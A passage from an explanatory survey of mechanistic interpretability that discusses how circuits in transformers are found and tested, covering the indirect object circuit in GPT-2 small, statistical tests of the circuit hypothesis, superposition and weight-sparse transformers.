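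A circuit can also be sufficient for a task it wasn't selected for. Mondorf and colleagues trained a separate neuron mask for each operation of a transformer that edits strings of symbols. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the full model, every circuit for a single-string operation scored above 0.94 on its own task. The circuits for swapping the first and last symbols and for writing the string twice also did well at copying, but the copying circuit couldn't do either of those tasks. Swapping leaves most of the string unchanged, so the swap circuit probably includes what copying needs. A name such as "swap circuit" comes from the task used to find the set and may be too narrow a description of what the set does.

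### Whether the intact model relies on the set

Wang and colleagues tested reliance by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. With $F$ for the average logit difference, $C$ for the circuit, $M$ for the model and $K$ for any subset of the circuit's heads, they required

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every $K$. They call this completeness. If a model has two separate routes to an answer and the circuit contains only one, removing that route disables the circuit but not the model, so the gap is large.

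The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues had no explanation for them. Some of the model's behaviour when heads are knocked out therefore depends on parts outside the circuit.

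Sufficiency alone would have favoured a smaller circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and the less clear-cut Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. Its logit difference differed from the full model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. But the smaller circuit did much worse on the completeness test with random subsets and whole classes of heads. Greedy search found similarly large completeness gaps for both circuits.

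Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such requirements into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should score higher than the model about half the time. The test allows anything from 40 to 60 per cent.
- *Independence*: with the circuit ablated, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts.
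- *Minimality*: removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they add random paths to the circuit and remove one new edge at a time.

The tests covered six circuits from earlier work. Two came from compiled programs. Two came from small transformers: the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit, which fills in variable names in Python documentation. The last two came from GPT-2 small, one for identifying indirect objects and the other for completing a range of years.

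| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| induction | fail | pass | pass |
| docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| range of years | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test checks whether a circuit scores above the model about as often as below it, and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores 3 above on half the prompts and 3 below on the rest passes. For both equivalence and independence, a pass means only that the test detected no difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real one.

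The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the years circuit, and about 20 per cent from the indirect object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. So neither circuit is as small as it could be, though both may still contain the parts that matter.

The circuits did better on less demanding tests. The indirect object and years circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size from the rest of the network.

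But damage from ablation can be misleading. When activations were replaced with those from an altered prompt, ablating only the indirect object circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. The same happened with the years circuit, but zero ablation didn't produce this pattern. Replacing every activation is the same as running the model on the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit's mixes activations from two prompts, which may push the output further from the original. Shi and colleagues conclude that this kind of damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

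### Evidence for roles and for the algorithm

Wang and colleagues' evidence is strongest for the Name Mover Heads. These heads put an average of 59 per cent of their attention on the correct name, and the more attention they give a name, the more they raise its logit. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the internal representations of various names through each head's weights. The name was among the top five predictions in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

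The S-Inhibition Heads needed a different experiment, because attention patterns show where a head reads but not what information it passes on. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads send two signals about the repeated name: which name it is, and where it first occurred. They separated the two by inserting the heads' outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal, for example, and using new names in the same positions makes the name signal irrelevant. Across six combinations, the logit difference was approximately

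$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. A mask could not have revealed this, because the heads stay on throughout and only the information they carry changes.

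Other roles have less support. Wang and colleagues traced the position signal to the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, but didn't have time for some checks on the weights of both. Induction Heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence. Here they supply a position, and Wang and colleagues didn't work out how.

The proposed algorithm has three steps: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. It should therefore fail if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23 per cent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John, whose name already occurred twice, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the rise wasn't caused simply by adding a sentence.

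This result only partly supports the algorithm. Taken literally, the algorithm would discard both names and leave no answer, but the model still preferred the right name on 77 per cent of these prompts. The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues add that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

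Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that checks the roles and the algorithm together. The researcher replaces each activation with its value from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a neuron only detects whether a number is even, its value on 4 should work just as well on 10. If the explanation leaves out something the model uses, these replacements should lower performance.

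### Why a small set can be hard to read

The number of heads in a circuit is a poor measure of how much computation it involves. The 26 heads in the indirect object circuit have about 5.1 million weights, but the test of the circuit also leaves all 12 MLP blocks running, which have another 56.6 million. So testing a circuit with 18 per cent of the heads uses about 73 per cent of the model's weights, not counting embeddings and biases. A single head can also have several functions. The S-Inhibition Heads, for example, carry two signals at once.

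Searching among neurons gives smaller units, but a neuron is often polysemantic, which means that it responds to several unrelated features of the text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several of them. For example, suppose two neurons represent three features:

| Feature in the text | First neuron | Second neuron |
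|---|---|---|
| quotation mark | 1 | 0 |
| French word | 1 | 1 |
| year | 0 | 1 |

Later layers can distinguish the features as long as only one is present. A quotation mark and a year together would look like a French word, but this does little harm if the two rarely occur together.

Suppose a researcher trains a mask on English prompts about quotation marks. The mask keeps the first neuron, which looks like a quotation mark detector because none of the prompts contain French. That description is wrong on French text. A mask trained on a task about French keeps both neurons, though neither represents French alone. Both masks are small and sufficient for their tasks, but they don't show what the neurons represent outside the chosen prompts.

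### Transformers trained with few weights

Researchers at OpenAI tried to prevent this tangling during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many features.

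They then trained masks to find circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. Their units are very small. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head or one coordinate that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight. They trained the masks with a straight-through estimator and used mean ablation. After training, they adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just met a target loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. When they selected nodes by gradient score instead, the circuits were much larger at every loss they tried.

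At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted edges. They pruned nodes, so in a dense model nearly every weight between connected nodes in the circuit counts as an edge, whether or not the task needs it. Pruning edges directly, which the researchers suggest as an improvement, might narrow the gap. They also tested whether the sparse model relied on its circuits by ablating only the circuit's nodes, and the model did much worse on the tasks.

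The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day analysing each by hand. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The circuit's main components have only 41 edges, including those that this task doesn't use, compared with 1,536 for a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 small.

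The second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. For example, one open bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. The sparse model did make this mistake, and stray open brackets in an earlier comment made it treat a flat list as nested. Correct predictions about new inputs like these support the proposed algorithm much better than a low loss on the original prompts would. But the researchers got such a simple description only after removing some redundant parts by hand and rescaling two activations to compensate.

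The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly understood. In the more complex tasks, many concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The circuits also don't fully pass causal scrubbing, because replacing an activation with a supposedly equivalent one often changed the result.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. The researchers haven't managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

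### Whether ordinary models have such circuits

These results don't show that a small mask over an ordinary model would be just as readable. The same pruning method also found sufficient circuits in the dense models, but these circuits were much larger. The three circuits analysed by hand all came from sparse models. Training forced those models to concentrate each computation in a few connections, which ordinary training does not do.

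There is some evidence that the two kinds of model work alike. The same tokens are hard for both to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starts. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists. This shared dependence on length is a fairly specific similarity, but a dense model could compute a similar average with many more neurons.

More direct evidence comes from a sparse model that the researchers trained alongside an existing dense one. At every layer, simple maps called bridges translate each model's activations into the other's. The researchers changed the one channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, then translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in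 a colon, showed a weaker effect in the expected direction.

This suggests that the dense model also represents the type of quotation mark in a form that a researcher can isolate and change. But the translated change is generally spread across many of the dense model's coordinates, and a mask over individual neurons can't select a pattern like that. The experiment therefore supports looking for a few directions in an ordinary model's activations more than looking for a few neurons.
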